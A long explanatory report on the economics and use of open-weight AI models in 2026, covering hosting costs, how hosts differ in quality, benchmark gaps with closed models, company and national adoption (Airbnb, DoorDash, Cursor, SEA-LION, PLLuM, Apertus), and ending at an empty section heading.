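Cost is only one reason to self-host. A hospital that would spend $20,000 a month to use K3 through a hosting provider could pay $160,000 a month to run it on its own servers. The extra $140,000 would keep patient records in the building and prevent an outside order from cutting off the model. The hospital would probably do better with a smaller model. GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, fits on a single eight-chip server at 4 bits for about $20,000 a month, and Qwen 3.8 27B would run on one chip for $2,500 a month.

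### What hosts offer and how they compete

Most use of very large open models outside the developers' own services probably goes through third-party hosts, though nobody has complete figures. The formula explains why. A host combines requests from thousands of customers in different time zones, which keeps its servers busy for much more of the day than any one customer could. It can also spread the cost of engineering across all of them.

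Hosts also add capacity that the developer lacks. Moonshot had so little spare capacity in July that it paused new subscriptions, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A closed developer in that position can only ration access or find a partner. Once K3's weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own chips.

Running K3 required new software. Most language models keep a growing record of every earlier token in a conversation. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead keeps a fixed-size summary, which it overwrites as it reads. This saves memory in long conversations but breaks the usual methods of storing processed text for reuse. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the group behind SGLang, a widely used free program for running models, worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to have a version ready on release day. Moonshot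 also contributed code to vLLM, a similar program. A host or hospital that wants to run a new open model without delay relies on this kind of help from the developer.

Hosts can compete on price, speed and reliability, but at first they hardly competed on price for K3. Willison counted seven hosts on the gateway OpenRouter on 27 July, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. The licence may have been a reason, since Moonshot could ask large hosts for a share of their revenue, or chips may have been scarce. Moonshot's later price cut suggests that someone could run the model for less than $15. K3.1 Pro has the same number of total and active parameters as K3, so it should cost about the same to run, and Moonshot sells its output for $10. Willison reports that Moonshot charges double for a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast.

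### Same weights, different answers

Two hosts can run the same weights under the same model name and return answers of different quality. A host can quantise the weights further to save memory or limit the length of answers to save time, and its software can mangle the format of the model's tool calls. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported an early test in which Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a high-school mathematics competition 32 times at each host and found surprisingly large differences between hosts.

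In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) turned the idea into a regular index. Its staff run the official weights on their own servers with the developer's recommended settings and treat that result as 100%. They give each host the same three tests, which cover software tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. They repeat the tests enough times to separate real differences from chance.

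On the science questions, the worst hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference result or less because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. On tool use, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. A customer could easily have blamed the model for either low score. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists other causes of variation, such as the host's default settings and how it handles long prompts.

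The August results did not include K3, which has its own weakness. Moonshot trained it to see all of its earlier reasoning at every step, and says quality may become "highly unstable" if the customer's software fails to send that reasoning back. Switching to K3 mid-conversation from another model can cause the same problem. So moving to K3 in an emergency, such as after a shutdown, takes more than changing the model name in a settings file.

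Gateways have started to filter out poor hosts. Chaudhary explains that OpenRouter offers a version of some open models that sends requests only to hosts with high tool-use scores and few customer complaints. A customer can also test a host by running its own tasks both there and on rented hardware with the official weights, a comparison that nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can make for those companies' closed models.

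### Open releases after K3

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights of K3.1 Pro came out in early November. The model cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Several other developers released large open models that autumn. The sizes, scores and endpoints below come from *开放权重模型比较*, a Chinese-language edition of Artificial Analysis' comparison of open models. An endpoint is one host's offer of a model, and a host can have more than one. The memory and chip columns use the same arithmetic as for K3, which assumes 4 bits per weight and excludes working memory.

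| Model and developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory for weights | 80 GB chips | Score | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 46 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 276 GB | 4 | 33 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 377 GB | 5 | 32 | 29 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 594 billion | 17 billion | 297 GB | 4 | 31 | 4 |
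| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 550 GB | 7 | 26 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 120 billion | 12 billion | 60 GB | 1 | 14 | 9 |

K3.1 Pro scores 13 points higher than the next-best model but needs more than four times as many chips. Among the lower-scoring models, more parameters don't reliably mean a higher score. Mistral Large 4 has twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but scores 7 points lower.

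The last column matters for dependence because customers can switch hosts only if a model has more than one. GLM-5.3 has many, but Mistral Large 4 had a single endpoint, from Mistral. Tencent's Hy4, a 774-billion-parameter model that ranked second to K3.1 Pro in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, was available only from Tencent. A company that builds on Hy4 without its own servers relies on one supplier, as it would with a closed model, until another host offers Hy4 or the company rents chips to run it.

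### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from about two to eight months. They differ mainly because they use different tests, and partly because they cover different models.

Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April, put the best open models 6 points behind GPT-5.5, the best closed one. In the company's later scores, K3 was 3 points behind Fable 5 in July, and K3.1 Pro, at 55, was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in October and ahead of every model from OpenAI and Google. Gaps from different dates are not directly comparable, because the company keeps replacing easy tests with harder ones, which changes the scale. Fable 5 scored 60 in June but only 50 on the version introduced in September. Programming and science each make up a quarter of the current score, according to Raschka, so it is also of little use for judging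 work such as translation or medical advice.

A gap in time is easier to interpret. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro at release was 64 days behind the first closed model with the same score. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months in June, according to yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI*. This measure leaves out how far the leading models have advanced since the matched model came out. When GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.4, Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of both.

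Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May, Epoch found that the best open models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 study. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Such averages hide larger gaps in some areas. Epoch's later work found a gap of about seven months in reasoning from photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

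CAISI reports the largest gaps. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, based on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of these, a restricted set of abstract puzzles and a software-engineering test that CAISI built itself, used questions DeepSeek could not have trained on. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models score better than they perform in practice.

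The two methods gave different lags for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, while the calculation from the Artificial Analysis index gave a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI's use of unseen questions is a good reason to take its longer estimate seriously, although as an American agency it may have some interest in finding that Chinese models are behind.

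Epoch's average and both of these CAISI assessments predate K3 or leave it out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does examine K3, but only its cyber capabilities. The evidence that Moonshot's models cut the gap in general capabilities with closed models to two or three months therefore comes almost entirely from one company's index. A buyer choosing between K3.1 Pro and a closed model would learn more from a week of trials on its own work than from these sources.

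## Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash: companies that build on Chinese models

Some American companies have compared models on their own work and chosen Chinese open-weight ones. Airbnb uses them to answer guests, and DoorDash uses them for programming and other internal work. The programming tool Cursor trained one further and sold it under its own brand. Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer, and they would keep their current models if every Chinese developer stopped serving foreigners, but they have no protection if the developers stop releasing new models. Many other companies now use open models too, but the most quoted figures, 60% or 70% of all tokens, overstate how much companies rely on them.

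### The House inquiry

Much of the detail about these three companies comes from an inquiry by the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China. The committees began it in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, and the two chairmen published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

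The chairmen, both Republicans, compare Chinese models to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They want the government to support American open-weight models, so they had a reason to stress how dependent companies have become. The companies had a reason to play down that dependence when they described how easily they could switch.

Neither side disputes why companies choose these models. In their July letter to DoorDash, partly reproduced in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairmen recognise that the models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more room for customisation. Their final report adds that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the same price and performance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor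 Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed.

### Airbnb: Qwen for customer support

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. They run on a service provider's machines in the United States.

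Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, disclosed in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) describes this remark as the committees' main reason for concern. Airbnb preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was, in Chesky's words, "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, 2025).

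Customer support suits open models well. The tasks are short and number in the hundreds of thousands a day, and a model much weaker than the best closed ones can write a usable summary of a phone call. Speed and price therefore matter more than a few extra benchmark points.

Guests' messages go to Airbnb's American provider, not to Alibaba. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told them it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, so Alibaba can't cancel a contract with Airbnb or raise its price.

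### DoorDash: 25 families of Chinese models

DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses a much wider range of models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It counted a family as deployed if computing and serving costs came to at least $5,000, so the 25 together may have cost as little as $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size.

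Andy Fang, DoorDash's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in July 2026 that the company delegates "lower-level work" in programming to Moonshot's Kimi (Fortune, 2026). In an earlier Fortune article (2026), Fang said that Kimi's work was both better and cheaper. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists taking inventory among the uses that the committees found across the three companies.

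DoorDash told the committees that it had not paid any Chinese developer either. It therefore cannot have bought access to Kimi through Moonshot's API, and must run the model on machines it owns or rents, or buy access from a third-party host.

DoorDash also estimated that it could replace most of these models almost immediately, but that one, built into a larger system, would take up to six months. A closed model in the same system might take just as long to replace, because engineers would have to rewrite its instructions and repeat their tests. But DoorDash could keep the old model running during those six months, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the government's order.

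### How Cursor turned Kimi into Composer 2

Cursor is a programming tool in which an AI model writes much of the code. Its users can choose closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing tools. When Cursor resells those models, its rivals set the prices it pays for them. Cursor gained an alternative in March 2026, when it launched its own flagship model, Composer 2.

Cursor first needed a base model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, wrote on X that month that the company had compared many open models by how well they predicted text and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had done best. This kind of test requires the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which are available for any downloaded model.

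Cursor then trained the model in two stages. In the first, continued pretraining, the model learns to predict more text, as it did in its original training. In the second, reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. For a programming model, the developer can score many attempts automatically by checking whether the code runs and passes its tests. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

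Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, the American host, which provided both the reinforcement-learning system and the machines that served the finished model. Composer 2 therefore did not run on Moonshot's servers. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. The committees reported that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, but Bot Mutiny and IANS report no such statement about Anysphere.

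Cursor did not name Kimi when it launched Composer 2. The House report notes that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Sanger then called the omission a mistake. Moonshot's K2 licence requires very large products to name the model, but Robinson said Cursor complied with the licence through its agreement with its hosting provider.

### What Cursor saved

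Prices give a rough estimate of how much a company saves by building on an open model instead of reselling a closed one. In July, GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8, so Opus cost about $22. Moonshot charged $4 for Kimi K2.6, a close relative of the model Cursor built on. A programming company that served its own version of Kimi for $4 would spend about $18 less per million output tokens than one that resold Opus 4.8 at list price, a saving of about 80%.

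The company must first recover what it spent on training:

output tokens needed to break even = cost of training ÷ saving per token

Suppose, for illustration, that the extra training cost $20 million. At $18 per million tokens, the company would break even after 1.1 trillion output tokens. If 10,000 programmers each used a million output tokens a day, that would take 111 days. A company with 100 such programmers would need about 30 years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Most small companies would do better to use an open model as it is or with light fine-tuning.

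Few companies can move all their work to cheaper models. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use Kimi and GLM. Since tokens from cheaper models can cost 80% less, a saving of 50% suggests that Coinbase still sent some work to expensive models.

Cursor also avoided training a base model. By Robinson's estimate, the base took a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training took three quarters, so training a similar base would have added about a third to Cursor's computing. This leaves out failed experiments, data collection and skilled staff, which may well cost more than the final run. Still, a third is a small enough increase that a growing company might accept it. In June, *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026) reported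 that Cursor had begun training a model from scratch with computing power from Elon Musk's xAI. The same article put Composer 2.5, which is still built on Kimi K2, at about the level of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it cites no independent test.

### How many companies use open models

Most figures on the use of open models come from gateways, which can count every token that passes through them but can't measure use elsewhere. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs one of the best-known gateways. Open-weight models processed 11% of its tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports a share of 36% for July.

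The often repeated figure of 62% is for a single day, 22 August (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, 2026). The share for the whole of August was 56% (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). By October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported more than 70%.

For its June and July shares, Vercel counted only four developers that serve their own models, all of them Chinese: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It left out Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and open models on independent hosts, so the true share was higher. Unlike Airbnb, the four developers' customers send text to the developer and rely on its service, though they can move to another host of the same weights if one exists.

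The share of customers was also much smaller than the share of tokens. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production, even by a broader count that included Qwen and gpt-oss. Between mid-August and mid-November, five of the six models used by the most teams came from Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*.

OpenRouter's customers have moved further toward open-weight models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, reports that open-weight models rose from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Most of these tokens come from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task and reread their earlier work each time. In October the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500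 for one from a person. In November, agents sent 79% of all tokens but made 21% of requests. A few programmers who run agents on cheap models all night can therefore change OpenRouter's token shares more than thousands of people asking questions.

Databricks, a data-management company, has data on thousands of enterprises that use its gateway, and these are probably more like ordinary large companies. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. In July, the share on Vercel's gateway was about five times as high as on Databricks'. Both shares have grown very fast, but application developers moved to open models months before large enterprises did.

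Ramp's spending data showed only slow growth up to July in the share of businesses that pay for services that host open models. Ramp counts each company once, regardless of how many tokens it uses, and cannot identify companies that run open weights on ordinary rented servers. Airbnb's use of Qwen does not affect the gateway figures or any Chinese developer's revenue.

Download counts reflect some of this hidden use but do not measure how heavy it is. According to the House report, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year from the leading site for open models. The total excludes closed models, which cannot be downloaded. A student who tries a small Qwen model once may add as much to the count as a host that serves it to a million people, and automated systems that download the same file every time they start can add far more.

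### Why open models get most of the tokens but little of the money

Open models process most of the tokens on some gateways, yet closed models still earn most of the revenue. If open models carry a share s of the tokens at an average price p, and closed models carry the rest at an average price q, then:

open share of spending = sp ÷ (sp + (1 − s)q)

Vercel reports that open models had 29% of tokens in June and just under 4% of spending. The formula gives that result if closed tokens cost ten times as much as open ones:

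0.29 × 1 ÷ (0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 10) = 0.29 ÷ 7.39 = 3.9%

In July, with 36% of tokens, open models took 8.6% of spending, which implies that closed tokens cost six times as much:

0.36 × 1 ÷ (0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 6) = 0.36 ÷ 4.20 = 8.6%

The gap narrowed because customers began using more expensive open models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Vercel attributes over 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending to Z.ai and Moonshot. Anthropic still accounted for 65% of spending in July and 30% of tokens.

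The same calculation reconciles figures that seem to conflict. The two shares imply a price for a token from an open model relative to one from a closed model, shown in the last column below.

| Where and when | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Implied relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's gateway, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% | about 1/10 |
| Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | about 1/6 |
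| Vercel's gateway, August 2026 (press reports) | 56% | 14% | about 1/8 |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73–78% | just over 25% | 1/10 to 1/8 |
| Older estimate cited by the Open Source Initiative | 20% | 4% | about 1/6 |

All five rows are consistent with open tokens costing between a tenth and a sixth as much as closed ones. Open models' share of tokens has risen far more than their relative price has changed, so most of the growth in their share of spending comes from volume.

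The August figure of 14% for open models' share of spending may be too low. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2% that month. If the average prices of open and closed tokens had stayed at July's levels, the rise in open models' token share from 36% to 56% would have cut the overall average by 24%, close to the reported fall. But open models would then have had 17.5% of spending. For their share to be 14%, the average price of an open token would have had to fall by about a fifth in a month when DeepSeek raised its prices. That could happen if customers shifted heavily to the cheapest open models, but July's figures are safer to use.

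Vercel and Databricks both estimate spending from published list prices for tokens, so their figures don't account for private discounts. The figures also exclude what a company pays for its own servers.

### The claim that 80% of start-ups use Chinese models

American politicians often cite a much larger figure for start-ups. In a letter about Chinese AI, Senator Cotton's office cited a report's estimate that almost four in five American start-ups build their products on Chinese models. The number appears to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He told *The Economist* in August 2025 that there was an 80% chance that a start-up was using a Chinese model, but he was talking only about start-ups that already used open models.

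Casado later explained that only about 20% to 30% of start-ups used open models at all. If 80% of that group used Chinese models, the share of all start-ups would be 16% to 24%. This estimate rests on one investor's impression of the companies that approach a single firm, and it does not measure how much of their work the models did. Casado's remark is not evidence that 80% of all start-ups use Chinese models, though the true share could now be well above 24% because use of these models has grown a great deal since then.

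### What these companies still depend on

Chinese developers can't withdraw the models that Airbnb and DoorDash already run, but they can change the licence on their next models. Kimi K3's licence requires large sellers of model access to negotiate with Moonshot. It would probably not affect Airbnb, because Airbnb uses models to serve its own guests. Fireworks would probably have to negotiate, and Cursor might have to as well if a programming tool built around a K3 model counts as selling access to it. The House chairmen think licence changes like this are how cheap models start to become expensive.

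Users of open models also need a steady supply of new ones. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens ran on models that had not been available there six months earlier. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, companies that compete on quality would suffer within months. The chairmen write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state funds and subsidised computing, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to their best models. Airbnb could probably manage with an ageing model for longer than Cursor. Summarising a support call doesn't get harder each year, but programmers soon switch to a tool with a better model.

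Cursor's plan to train its own base model would free it from Moonshot's release schedule and licences. It would also make Cursor dependent on the data centres of xAI, which develops and sells its own models.

Customers who buy software built on an AI model may not know whose model it is. Until a developer identified Composer 2's base model, a company that had banned Chinese models could have been using one in its programmers' editors without knowing. The chairmen write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", and they propose that suppliers list the models in their products. DoorDash could answer the committees in detail because it had a process for approving models and tracked what each one cost to run. A company that buys finished software has no such records unless its suppliers provide them, and without them it cannot estimate how long replacing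 a model would take.

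## Singapore, Poland and Switzerland: national models from open weights

Like Cursor, governments that want a model in their own languages can adapt a foreign open-weight model or train one from scratch. Singapore and Poland adapt foreign models, while Switzerland trained its own, Apertus. All three can run their models without anyone's permission, an ability many politicians called for after the shutdown of Fable 5. But Singapore and Poland still rely on foreign companies for each new base model, and Apertus performs well below the best open-weight models. All three countries also train on Nvidia chips.

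Sovereign AI is a state's aim of controlling the models, computers and data it relies on. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. It was written by a co-author of an index of such projects at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Of the 50 projects, 40 disclose how they built their models: 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model and four did both. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the base models. Of the 36 known uses of a base model, 14 were of Meta's Llama, seven of models from France's Mistral and five of Alibaba's Qwen.

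### How to adapt a model to a language

The work starts with the choice of a base model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers built mainly on English split other languages into smaller pieces. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on Poland's models, reports that Mistral 7B's tokenizer uses 3.14 tokens per Polish word and 1.88 per English word. A Polish text therefore takes about two-thirds more computation to process than an English one with the same number of words. The team added Polish tokens to Llama 3.1's vocabulary, which reduced the count from 4.27 per word to 3.30. But they had time to train that version on only 10 billion tokens, and it scored worse than models that kept the old tokenizer and were trained on the whole Polish corpus.

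Developers then continue pretraining the model, as Cursor did with Kimi, but on a large amount of text in the new language. They mix in English, code and mathematics so that the model keeps its other abilities. Singapore's team also uses translation pairs between English and regional languages, in both directions. Poland's team finished with about 500 million tokens of its best text while making steadily smaller updates to the weights, a step called annealing. Annealed models scored much higher than models trained without this step.

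The model can now continue a Polish text but is still poor at following requests. Instruction tuning addresses this by training it on examples of requests and good answers. Poland used about 77,000 examples, roughly half of them written by people. Small sets can fix specific problems. For example, training on fewer than 100 well-written emails taught the model Polish rules for greetings and punctuation.

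The last stage is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Poland needed this stage for safety because it started from base models that lacked the safeguards of their developers' chat versions. After instruction tuning alone, the 12-billion-parameter PLLuM gave unsafe answers to 78% of harmful test prompts, compared with 22% for Mistral's own chat version. Preference training cut PLLuM's rate to 1%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.6% to 3.3%.

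In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) used 600 questions about Polish history, geography, culture and language to measure how much each stage adds. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Base model | Original developer's chat version | Base with Polish instructions only | With continued pretraining and instructions | With preference training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
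| Mistral Nemo 12B | 23.0 | 22.3 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 35.3 | 32.2 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7 | 24.7 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8 | 38.7 | 65.2 | 66.3 |

Nearly all the improvement came from continued pretraining. Training on Polish instructions alone made three of the four models worse. The adapted 12-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 both scored 59.5, while OpenAI's o1 scored 89.2.

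Adaptation added less to general knowledge. On a set of Polish school and professional exams, the 8-billion-parameter PLLuM scored 47.7 and Meta's own version scored 47.4. The Mixtral-based PLLuM gained 11 points, so the benefit depends on the base model. Specialised subjects remain difficult. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a paper on a rival Polish model, reports that PLLuM-12B scored 36.5 on Polish medical board exams and Bielik scored 50.2. Mistral Large, a general model about ten times their size, scored 64.3.

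### Singapore: changing the base model

AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Every later generation has started from another developer's weights. Version 2 used Llama 3, and version 3 used Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection includes models built on Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, although TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented version 4 as a change of supplier. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced version 4.5 in May 2026, built on newer Qwen and Gemma models. Version 4.8 followed in September, built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

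Singapore's SEA-LION shares a S$70 million programme (about US$52 million) with a second national model (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). Tan, a government minister, said that SEA-LION was not meant to compete with the world's best models. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and Singapore trained the SEA-LION version on another 100 billion, or 0.3% more.

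The computing is cheap too. AI Singapore's technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), describes the training of the larger of its two models, which has 120 billion parameters. Continued pretraining on 33.5 billion tokens took 32 Nvidia H200 chips for 187 hours, and the later stages took about 112 chips for a day, for a total of roughly 8,700 chip-hours. At the H100 rental price used above for Kimi K3, about $3.40 an hour, the final run would cost about $30,000. H200s cost more, and this estimate excludes failed experiments, data and staff.

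On SEA-HELM, a benchmark that AI Singapore developed with native speakers, this model averaged 63.4 across seven languages, compared with 49.3 for Nvidia's original. It gained most where the original was weakest:

| Language | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
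| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |

A score of 31 is still too low for a public service in Burmese. The smaller 30-billion-parameter model improved only from 46.9 to 51.6. *SEA-LION-v4.8* compares its models only with Nvidia's, so a ministry cannot use it to judge whether a closed model would do better.

The new base model is also less efficient for some languages. Nvidia's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer for Khmer, Lao and Tamil, so the same Tamil document takes far more computation to process and fills more of the model's context window. The team kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing trained parts of the model.

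There is less evidence of government use in Singapore than in Poland or Switzerland. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes uses by local businesses and non-profit organisations. Some versions of SEA-LION run on an ordinary laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which makes them practical for small firms.

### Poland: an assistant for citizens

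Poland's digital ministry commissioned PLLuM from six public research institutions and owns the results. Lewkowicz (2025) puts the budget at 14.5 million złoty for 2024 and 19 million for 2025, together about $9 million. The team trained on two Polish public computing clusters, one with 304 Nvidia H100s and the other with 440 Nvidia GH200s.

The team also tried to avoid a foreign base model by building a Polish tokenizer and training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. It used its whole corpus of about 180 billion tokens, some 140 billion of them Polish. The model wrote grammatical Polish but often made things up, and it scored far below adapted models of the same size. Kocoń and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of text, since developers typically train English models on trillions of tokens.

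Copyright made the shortage worse, because only about 30 billion tokens came from openly licensed sources. The team therefore trained some models on the full corpus, labelling them "nc" for non-commercial, and others on only the openly licensed text. An "nc" model has the best score in the table of Polish knowledge, 68.2.

For public administration, the team wrote a test of 100 questions, each with five passages from government websites. A model has to answer from the passages, cite them, and decline if they do not contain the answer. The 70-billion-parameter PLLuM scored 89.7, compared with 81.7 for the Llama model of the same size and 90.2 for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1. The 8-billion-parameter PLLuM scored 85.8, compared with 65.7 for the Llama model of that size. These scores probably overstate PLLuM's ability somewhat, because its training included questions about documents from the same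 government websites. Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters and no special Polish training, scored 89.2. A government that only needs answers from supplied documents might have done nearly as well by waiting for a better general model.

PLLuM now powers a chatbot in mObywatel, Poland's state app for digital identity documents and public services. Standerski (2026), a minister in the digital ministry, told parliament that the chatbot went live on 31 December 2025. OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026) reports 600,000 uses in the first two months. Users approved of 62% of the individual answers they rated, but only 44% of ratings for whole conversations were good or very good, and another 44% were bad or very bad.

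The bad ratings may be due to the chatbot's sources rather than its model. According to the OECD, the main difficulty was finding good data, since official documents were sometimes outdated and rarely in a consistent format. The team limited the chatbot to sources under the digital ministry's control, so it cannot answer questions about much of the Polish state.

### Switzerland: training from scratch

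*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model built mainly by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It is not built on a foreign model. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of public data, about 40% of it in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German. The developers published the weights, training code and data, and CSCS (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0.

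A standard approximation shows how much more computing this takes than adaptation:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Apertus 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

SEA-LION v4.8 120B, continued pretraining: 6 × 12 billion × 33.5 billion = 2.4 × 10²¹

Apertus needed about 2,600 times as many operations. Switzerland could run them because it already had Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Apertus uses a significant share of the country's public computing, and Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports some debate about whether it should.

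Apertus is good at translation but weak at much else. In its developers' own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, told Swissinfo that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added images and audio and improved reasoning. The Zurich agency Liip tested this version for answering citizens' questions and found it better than before but still behind commercial models, particularly in keeping to the sources supplied, and has not used it for clients.

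The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino runs Apertus on its own premises to translate administrative documents, including personal files from its migration office. ti&m, a Swiss software company, says the Federal Supreme Court is piloting the model. The project's community lead knows of at least 70 deployments, far fewer than the model's four million downloads.

### What adapted models inherit

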